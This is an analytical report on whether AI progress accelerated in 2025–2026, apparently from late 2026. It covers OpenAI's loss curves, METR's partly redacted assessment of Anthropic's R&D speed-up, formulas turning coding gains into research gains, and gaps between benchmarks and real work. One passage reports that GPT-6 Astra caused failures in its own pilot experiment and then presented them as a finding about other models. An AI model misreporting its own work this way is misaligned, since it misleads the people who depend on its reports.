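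The gap between the two changes also differs between the companies. OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling faster more than a year after its benchmark scores began rising faster. By nostalgebraist's estimate, Anthropic's scores began rising about twice as fast only in late 2025, so its two changes seem to have come within months of each other. A fixed delay between benchmark scores and loss can't explain both cases. The timing probably depends on when each company made progress on each stage of training.

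### Did AI systems speed up the research?

AI agents improved a great deal in late 2025, shortly before OpenAI's loss began to fall, so they are an obvious candidate for the cause. Pretraining research also suits them, because a computer can check whether the loss has fallen.

But the timing makes AI help a more plausible cause of the later part of the fall than of its beginning. If a large training run takes three to four months, a model that was ready in March 2026 must have started training by about the end of 2025, and OpenAI's researchers must have developed many of the methods before that. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of pretraining advances could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027, so he doesn't seem to think it has already arrived.

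AI assistance also does little to explain the mismatch. Agents that can help with pretraining should be able to help with reinforcement learning too, and faster progress on both would have raised benchmark scores. The best evidence on how much agents contribute isn't public. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even to the METR staff who saw it.

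### Which data would settle it?

Companies already have most of the data needed to choose between these explanations. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of release dates. If the 2026 models are close to the curve extrapolated from older models, OpenAI mainly scaled up. If they are far below it, better methods or data explain most of the improvement. To separate delayed gains from new ones, OpenAI would also have to disclose when its researchers found each major improvement. If gw is right, many of them would date from 2024 and 2025.

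A shared test set would deal with much of the artefact problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build one for all the leading companies. It should include several kinds of new text, and loss should be measured per character so that differences between tokenizers don't affect the results. They warn that even then the comparison can fail if a company trains its models for something other than predicting the next token. In their extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

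Testing METR's hypothesis requires a different experiment. Researchers could give OpenAI's models from 2024 to 2026 the same tests twice, once with a strict limit on output and once without. If the hypothesis is correct, scores with the limit should follow the loss record, rising slowly until early 2026 and quickly afterwards, and most of the 2024 speed-up should appear only in scores without the limit.

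The next few base models will also help show whether the faster pace reflects a backlog or a lasting change. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would enter that range in about five months at its pace since February 2026, but in about a year and a half at its average pace since GPT-4.

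## Has progress sped up since late 2025, and is AI itself the cause?

Anthropic's models have probably been improving faster since late 2025, and AI systems probably contribute a good deal to the current pace. The public evidence for the speed-up is a trend line with a wide margin of error. The claim that AI caused most of the speed-up depends mainly on the judgement of METR staff who saw confidential data.

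### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's own list of what it reviewed, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

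Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, saying they could help other developers go faster. That reason is credible, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the most important steps in METR's reasoning.

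METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

### Twice as fast on Anthropic's own index

METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own index, the AECI, which includes unreleased models.

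| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

Anthropic progressed 1.9 times as fast as before, making nearly two years' worth of progress in one. The 95% interval seems to rule out a small speed-up, but only if the main analysis is the right one. Other ways of doing the analysis give results from almost no change to nearly triple the earlier pace, which is why METR's own range is wider than the interval.

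Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which needn't mean 1.9 is wrong. METR also warns that the models are saturating Anthropic's benchmarks, so the newest scores depend on fewer informative tests.

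Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

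The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as a threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that, to count as "dramatically accelerated progress" under the policy, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automation must be a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The public data give an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to determine whether Anthropic is above or below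 two.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, this would mean that it would be advancing at 1.2 times the old pace without AI's contribution. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. It thinks factors other than AI probably helped start the speed-up in late 2025, so the 80% applies to the pace in autumn 2026, not to the whole year.

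### One speed-up per company

nostalgebraist, who dates OpenAI's speed-up to 2024 and Anthropic's to late 2025, proposes a cause that doesn't involve AI doing research. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did.

According to nostalgebraist, each company sped up once, by about a factor of two. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents weren't good enough at the time.

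A company can double its pace without changing the frontier's for quite a while. In this made-up example, company A gains 14 points every year, while company B gains 9 in the first year and 18 a year after that:

| Year | Company A | Company B | Frontier | Frontier's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 130 | 130 | |
| 1 | 144 | 139 | 144 | 14 |
| 2 | 158 | 157 | 158 | 14 |
| 3 | 172 | 175 | 175 | 17 |

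Company B sped up at the end of year 1, but the frontier didn't speed up until B overtook A during year 3. Something similar could explain why Epoch AI found a clear bend in the frontier in 2024 and then a straight line through mid-2026, while METR found a doubling at Anthropic. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic was already improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company sped up, so after its own speed-up it was the faster of the two and could catch up.

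A late gain from reinforcement learning would explain well when Anthropic's speed-up began. The faster pace could also last without help from AI, since the frontier kept to its new pace for almost two years after 2024. But Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the faster pace began, so this explanation works only if Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning some time later. METR also saw Anthropic's separate metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, and still guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration.

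METR and nostalgebraist may agree about late 2025 and differ mainly over what has sustained the pace since. If reinforcement learning is the cause, Anthropic's trend line should keep its new slope until the easy gains from the method are used up. If AI is doing a growing share of the research, the line should bend upward again as the agents improve. A year of data is too little to tell which is right, and the metrics that METR saw aren't public.

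### Was it a single jump?

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, roughly in the middle of the period METR studied. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models can argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace.

Over a short period, a one-time jump looks a lot like a faster pace. Suppose Anthropic had been gaining 8 points a year, and Mythos added another 8 all at once. The company would have gained 16 points between October 2025 and October 2026, the same as if its pace had doubled. By October 2027, the total gain would be 24 points if Mythos was a single jump and 32 if the pace had doubled. Mythos was probably several times larger than Anthropic's earlier models, which could explain a one-time jump.

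METR's data include newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document, and argues that a single jump doesn't fit the longer series. METR's finding on training compute also counts against the idea that Anthropic simply trained a much bigger model.

Unreleased models can distort a trend if their dates aren't comparable with the others. If a chart dated older models by their public release and the newest ones by when they were first ready, three months before release, it would show fifteen months of progress within twelve. A true speed-up of 1.5 would then look like 1.9. An error of this size would matter a great deal for the safety threshold, but it couldn't create the whole acceleration.

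### From faster coding to faster research

Claims that AI speeds up research often start from a figure for coding. But coding is only part of the job, and the rest sets a limit:

research speed-up = 1/((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of research time that goes into coding and k is how many times faster coding becomes. If half of research time is coding and coding becomes 8 times faster, coding takes a sixteenth of the original total time and the other half is unchanged. Research then goes 1/(0.5 + 0.0625), or about 1.8, times as fast. Even with instant coding, it could only go twice as fast.

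The same formula explains why a large speedup on a test may have a modest effect. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make some training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. If the original code took up half the running time of a larger job, Opus 4's version would make the whole job 1.5 times as fast, and Mythos Preview's version would make it just under 2 times as fast.

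The most quoted figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

Anthropic measured the amount of code, whereas k is the speed of coding, so setting k to 8 doesn't show that research there goes 1.8 times faster. The formula assumes that each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If that were true, and half of research time had gone into coding, the amount of useful code could at most have doubled, because the other work would still take as long as before. An eightfold rise means that people at Anthropic now write a lot of code they wouldn't have bothered with before.

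Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a more general formula that allows for this:

research speed-up = ((1 − s) + s·k^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

The new quantity, σ, measures how easily researchers can replace other work with code, for example by running an extra experiment instead of thinking longer about which one to run. When σ is 0, this is the bottleneck formula again. As σ approaches 1, it becomes k^s. If we assume that researchers divide their time sensibly and used to spend half of it coding, we can work out what an eightfold rise in code implies for each value of σ:

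| Can code replace other work? | Coding speed-up | Time now spent coding | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 23-fold | 17% | 2.7-fold |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 8-fold | 50% | 2.8-fold |
| Easily (σ = 2) | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.9-fold |

The last column barely changes because two effects cancel. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will have moved time away from coding, so coding must have become far faster for them to produce eight times as much code. If code is a good substitute, they will have moved time towards coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. Kwa therefore doesn't need to know σ, which nobody has measured for AI research.

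Kwa does need to make the much shakier assumption that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. In an earlier METR experiment, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Some of the new code also hardly matters for research, and some belongs to products such as Claude Code. Commenting on a draft of Kwa's analysis, Nate Rush suggested that AI might write 1.5 times as many lines for the same work, and that about half of the code left after adjusting for this might have very little value. That would leave 2.7 times as much useful code, and a research speed-up of 1.6.

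After allowing for these doubts, Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, from coding agents alone, though Kwa says that others at METR disagree. The code figure is more useful for timing. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Most of the rise therefore came after the AECI had begun to climb faster, which supports METR's view that something other than AI helped start the acceleration.

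### How much faster must the researchers be?

Making researchers 2.5 times faster doesn't make AI progress 2.5 times faster. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, works out how much labour would have to speed up for overall progress to double.

Progress comes from both training compute and better methods. Compute hasn't started growing faster, so better methods must account for the whole increase in the rate of progress. If methods used to account for 56% of progress, as in the earlier example of compute growing fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, they would have to improve 2.8 times as fast to double the overall rate. Cotra's range is about 2.5 to 3 times.

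Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9 times as much, to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour every month. Cotra's final, very uncertain estimate is about 10 times as much labour, which would mean that researchers at Anthropic get ten days of work done every day.

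We can run the same steps forwards from the code figures, leaving out the part about ideas getting harder to find:

| Starting point | Speed-up of labour | Faster progress on methods | Faster progress overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush's discounts applied to the code figure | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Code figure taken at face value | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| METR's judgement (80% of a doubling) | 5.9 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

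Faster coding alone probably can't explain what METR thinks AI has contributed. AI would also have to help a lot with other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, or have become much more useful between the spring and October. Either is possible, since Kwa's calculation leaves out all help with non-coding work, and Anthropic's models improved considerably over the summer.

Anthropic's staff say informally that internal models make them about 12 times more productive, which is close to Cotra's figure. This is weak support, since developers in METR's earlier experiment believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold speed-up as one where Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI systems and having technical employees who, without AI, did four hours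 of work in every hour. In the spring, Ryan Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached even a fourfold speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

### The computing power behind the experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in the compute Anthropic uses to train its models, but companies also use a great deal of compute to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this second use deserves much of the credit that METR gives to AI. The argument starts from a formula of Greenblatt's:

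progress on methods ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

When AI lets researchers produce more ideas, a company has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. Tadepalli assumes that Anthropic increased its research compute in proportion to the help it got from AI, and concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. A rough calculation gives a similar result. If labour and research compute grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the combined effect on a log scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

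Tadepalli shows that Anthropic had a reason to expand its research compute, but not that it did. By You's estimate, the company's spending on compute and infrastructure grows about fourfold a year, but that total includes training models and serving customers. To explain an acceleration, research compute would also have to be growing faster than it did before October 2025, and no public figure shows that it is.

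There is also no single correct way to divide the credit when the effects of two causes multiply. Suppose labour and research compute both rose fourfold, making progress on methods four times as fast. The speed-up would have been only 1.9-fold without the extra labour and 2.1-fold without the extra compute, so each input seems responsible for about half. If Anthropic bought the compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, AI could reasonably get credit for the whole effect. But a limit on research compute would still slow progress, however the credit is divided.

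### Can AI do the research itself?

AI would have to help with nearly everything researchers do to speed up their labour sixfold. By the bottleneck formula, it would have to do at least five-sixths of the work, even if it did that part instantly. Some of the remaining work, like deciding which ideas are worth testing, may be the hardest to automate.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI can't yet make a highly significant contribution on its own to the most important parts of model training. But researchers told METR about "signs of life" that suggest this could change soon. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it likewise wrote that AI was mainly speeding up engineering, not research judgement.

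METR's finding is compatible with a large speed-up, because it concerns what AI can do alone. If people choose the problems and throw out the bad ideas, an agent that does the engineering can save them a lot of time. Agents can also do increasingly non-routine engineering. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. A tenfold speed-up is harder to reconcile with METR's finding, because it would require that people do no more than a tenth of the original work at their old speed.

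Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't tell how closely METR looked at research judgement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track what share of the company's research is done by AI. This would help, but readers will need to interpret the figure carefully. By the bottleneck formula, a rise from 80% to 90% would double the greatest possible speed-up, from 5-fold to 10-fold. If the remaining 10% consists of decisions that still need people, progress could stay near that limit for some time.

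## Why do models do worse at real work than their test scores suggest?

Most tests give a model a clearly defined task and use a program to check the answer. At work, people often have to find out what is wanted, fit their work to what colleagues have already done, and satisfy someone who will judge the result. Models are weaker at this than at producing an answer that passes a check. Several studies have found a large gap between test scores and performance at real work, but there is much less evidence on whether the gap is growing.

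### The slowdown of early 2025

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on large projects they already knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Most used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet built in.

METR (2026) reports in a later update that developers in its trial took 19% longer on tasks when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

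The slowdown in METR's trial is weak evidence about today's models, but the developers' misjudgment of their own speed still matters because companies use staff surveys to estimate how much AI helps. In a thread quoted by wunan, Hjalmar Wijk says that heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 at Anthropic reported a median speed-up of 2x and a mean above 3x, and he suspects that these figures are inflated. The developers in METR's trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's users did the same, a reported speed-up of 2x would be about 1.3x, though nobody knows whether the error is the same size in both groups.

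METR also thought that a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence, because of its framing, small sample and coarse answer options. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In a larger survey of its own in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed (how much less time tasks take) and value (how much more useful the results are to the person or team). The two can differ a lot: a developer who uses AI to make ten extra charts in an hour may have worked very fast without producing anything a colleague needs.

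### The follow-up that developers avoided

In August 2025, METR began repeating the trial with newer tools, using 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI had no effect.

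METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those METR surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Leaving a few such tasks out of a trial can greatly change its result. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each without AI and 4.5 with it, and two that take 20 hours each without AI and 2 with it. AI cuts the total time by half, from 80 hours to 40. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the trial will show a time saving of only 10%.

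METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so it was hard to tell how long each task took. One developer finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that newer models speed developers up materially. That seems likely, but the conclusion depends on what developers told METR as well as on the measured times. METR has since looked for data that don't require anyone to give up AI. METR's *Notes* describe Amy Deng's analysis of 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with Claude Code, which aimed to find an upper bound on the time saved. Transcripts tend to overstate the saving because they include work that people wouldn't have done without AI.

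### Comparing a new model with an old one

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot, published on 30 November, that avoids both kinds of selection. Nobody had to give up AI, because all participants had it, and nobody could hold back the tasks best suited to AI, because everyone was given the same one. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which was released about four months later. Participants then had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is extra training on a small, specialised dataset. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, which METR counts as a 1.8-fold speed-up.

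| Study | Comparison | Change in working time |
|---|---|---|
| Trial of early 2025 | AI or no AI, own tasks | 19% more |
| Follow-up from August 2025, returning developers | AI or no AI, own tasks | 18% less |
| Follow-up from August 2025, new developers | AI or no AI, own tasks | 4% less |
| Pilot of November 2026 | Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, one fixed task | 45% less |

The pilot doesn't show how much faster people work with Fable 5 than without AI. Fable 5 made them 2.7 times as fast on this task if Opus 4.6 made them 1.5 times as fast, but 1.8 times as fast if Opus 4.6 didn't help at all. We also can't read the table from top to bottom as a trend, because its last row addresses a different question from the others.

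The 1.8 figure also depends on how quickly progress slows. Suppose people using Opus 4.6 had cut the script's running time by 60% after four and a half hours and by only 64% after eight. With a model that was slightly better throughout, they would have reached 64% hours earlier, but the final scripts would hardly differ. Success on this task could also be measured by timing the script, so the pilot can't show whether Fable 5 helps as much with work that is harder to judge.

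### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, a model receives the code from before the fix and a description of the problem, then writes a change. One set of automated tests checks that the problem is gone, and another checks that everything that worked before still works. A score of 60% therefore seems to mean that the model could fix 60% of such problems in real work.

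METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 code changes written by five AI models. The changes covered 95 problems from three projects, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR mixed in 47 changes by human developers that the projects had originally accepted. The reviewers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes the reviewers accepted 34% of the time scores 50%. Without this adjustment, the gap would have averaged 35 percentage points instead of 24.

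Some of the rejected changes were only wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke other code or didn't fix the problem. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 4 Opus passed review only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were due only to code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved on code quality. GPT-5 was clearly weaker in this area than Anthropic's models.

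Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write a test to confirm one particular change, so it may reject a different solution that works just as well. To check for this, METR had maintainers review changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and the maintainers found a valid solution to only one of the problems. In this sample, at least, the tests were more often too lenient than too strict.

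Each model in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after the first review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is more than a year old.

A high rejection rate helps explain how a capable model could save no time. For example, a developer might need 60 minutes to do a task alone, or 30 minutes to instruct an AI and check its work. If half of the AI's attempts are unusable and the developer then starts from scratch, the average is 30 + 0.5 × 60 = 60 minutes, the same as without the AI. If only one attempt in five is unusable, the average falls to 42 minutes.

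### Epoch's own work

Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judges the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In the November round, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models score about the same on the ECI. None of the six models tested met the staff standard on any task.

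The October article reports that GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, though its own mistake had caused them. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still made a cluttered chart. In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

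A model that meets 65% of the requirements hasn't done 65% of the job, since it may have met the easy ones. Nor does a higher score mean many more usable results. If a report has 20 requirements and a model's chance of meeting each is independent of the others, the share of faultless reports is the chance raised to the 20th power:

| Requirements met | Reports with no faults |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
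| 82% | 2% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Real faults tend to occur together, so more reports would have no faults than the table suggests, and a person can often fix one or two faults quickly. But usable results probably arrive late and then quickly become more common. This has already happened with basic charts. Epoch dropped that task from its trial because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates the step.

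The 17-point difference shows that two models with the same overall benchmark score can perform very differently at a particular job, but it doesn't mean Fable 5.2 is better at work in general. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, the benchmark of well-paid professions, but rated it poorly at software engineering. An employer would learn more from trying both models on a few of its own tasks than from either ranking.

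### Work that depends on judgement

For one of the open-ended tasks in METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues had models design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. The researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

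The same summary also reports that METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the summary's other finding, but they may both be true if a design can meet a minimum standard and still not be worth running. In that case, a count of useful designs would have stayed at zero all year even though the models had improved.

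Whether AI can speed up AI research by itself depends more on how well it designs evaluations and chooses research directions than on how well it does most office tasks. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, largely because it did well in a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

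### Separating the causes

These studies point to at least five causes. Each suggests a change that should shrink the gap if that cause is important:

| Cause | Change that should shrink the gap |
|---|---|
| Automatic scoring passes poor work | Have people grade the benchmark answers too |
| The model lacks context | Give it the documents and history a colleague would have |
| The goal is unclear | Spell out every requirement in advance |
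| The model is unreliable | Let it try several times and keep the best result |
| Developers aimed RL at verifiable tasks | Train it on work that people have graded |

Researchers have properly tested only the first explanation, in METR's study of code changes, where human graders rejected about half of the apparent successes. Lack of context must explain some of those rejections, because a newcomer to a project wouldn't know its unwritten conventions either. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of them. But missing context can't be the whole explanation, since Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style and didn't pick up what they had in common.

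Repeated attempts solve the reliability problem only if someone or something can pick out the good ones. A program can do this on verifiable tasks. On Epoch's tasks, a person would have to, because Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. Without that person, a model would gain little from drawing several versions of a chart.

Unclear goals and the focus of reinforcement learning are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because developers have trained models least on the tasks with the least clear goals. WeirdML partly separates the two, since its tasks are easy to score but developers had little reason to train for them. Progress on WeirdML hasn't accelerated, which suggests that what developers train on matters even when the goal is clear, though this is only one benchmark.

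Some results don't fit a simple division between checkable work and other work. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the cheaper Opus 5.5 still beats Fable 5.2 on two benchmarks where a judge rates the finished work. But Fable 5.2 made a large gain on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of 240 real freelance projects. According to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article, GPT-5 had automated only 1.7% of these projects and the best agent 2.5%. The same reader notes that about 46% of the failures were work below a professional standard, and about 36% were incomplete or malformed files. Models can fix incomplete or malformed files by checking that each file opens and contains everything the client asked for, which needs no taste or judgement.

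### A constant lag or a growing gap?

Models may reach a given level on real work a fixed time after they reach it on benchmarks, or that delay may be growing. A forecaster can correct for a constant delay of one year by moving every predicted date a year later, but a growing delay means that the benchmark trend overstates the pace of progress as well as the level.

A gap in percentage points can't distinguish the two. In the earlier example, scores on the hard test were always exactly four years behind scores on the easy one, but the gap grew from 48 points to 68 and then 76 before falling back to 68. A commentator who looked only at the first three years would have reported a widening gap.

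METR's study of code changes has the same problem. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores did, but this doesn't show that the passing code was getting worse. On the 95 problems, test scores rose by about 28 points a year, from 30 passes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 63 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. If maintainers had accepted the same share of passing changes throughout, a little over half, acceptance would still have risen about 12 points a year more slowly. METR calls the evidence of a widening gap weak. The widening almost disappears when only record-setting models count, and in one of the three projects acceptance rose faster than test scores.

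We can also express the gap as a delay. Adjusting for the average acceptance rate lowers Claude 4.5 Sonnet's test score from 66% to about 38%, a level that test scores had passed roughly a year earlier.

The best argument that test scores and real work diverge comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), in which the writer Ramez Naam compared the length of tasks that models complete at work inside OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from the models' ECI scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated figures were 33 times OpenAI's own and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, work at OpenAI lags the extrapolation by about a year and a half. Naam also found that the lag grew between June and October 2026, because OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly than the extrapolation did.

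That comparison has weaknesses of its own. It compares real work with an extrapolation instead of METR's measured horizons, and 80% horizons are sensitive to the choice of curve. Employees also decide which tasks to give the models, so if they hand over messier work as the models improve, the measured task length will grow slowly even while the models get better at any given kind of task. Four months is also a short time to establish a trend. There is clearly still some gap, because Newsroom America reports that OpenAI itself finds its models weaker on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite.

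Giving successive models the same real tasks, with the same people marking the work, would provide better evidence. Epoch's two rounds are a start. If both used the same tasks and marking, OpenAI's best model made no progress between October and November while Anthropic's gained 17 points, even though both rose on the ECI. But if Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average could stay near 65% for years while models take over more of the work. Epoch would need to keep those tasks in the score and include some human work in each round to check that the markers haven't become stricter.

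The results should then be expressed as dates. Suppose models first scored 50% on a benchmark in January 2026 and 80% in January 2027. If they reached comparable levels on real work in January 2027 and January 2028, the lag would have stayed at one year. If they did not reach the second level until January 2029, the lag would have doubled to two years. Measuring the lag this way requires deciding which levels are comparable, which is easy for accepted code changes and much harder for research plans. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, so for the work that matters most to automated research, forecasters may have no measured lag for some time.

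## What do adoption, revenue and productivity figures show?

Firms and consumers decide whether AI is worth using and paying for, so their choices are a useful check on test scores. The evidence in late 2026 is mixed. About a fifth of American firms use AI, and that share is rising slowly. Revenue at the two leading AI companies is about five times what it was a year earlier. But output per hour in the United States is growing no faster than its average rate since 2019.

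### A fifth of firms

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% said yes between December 2025 and early May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. Poleg's dashboard shows that by August the share using AI ranged from roughly a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest. Most firms are small, so the overall figure was probably a little over 20%.

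The longer trend is harder to read because the Bureau changed its question. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the survey asked about AI used in "producing goods or services" until November 2025, and now asks whether a business uses AI in "any of its business functions". A bakery that uses a chatbot only for advertising could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one, so a graph that joins the two series has a jump caused by the new wording, not by growth in AI use.

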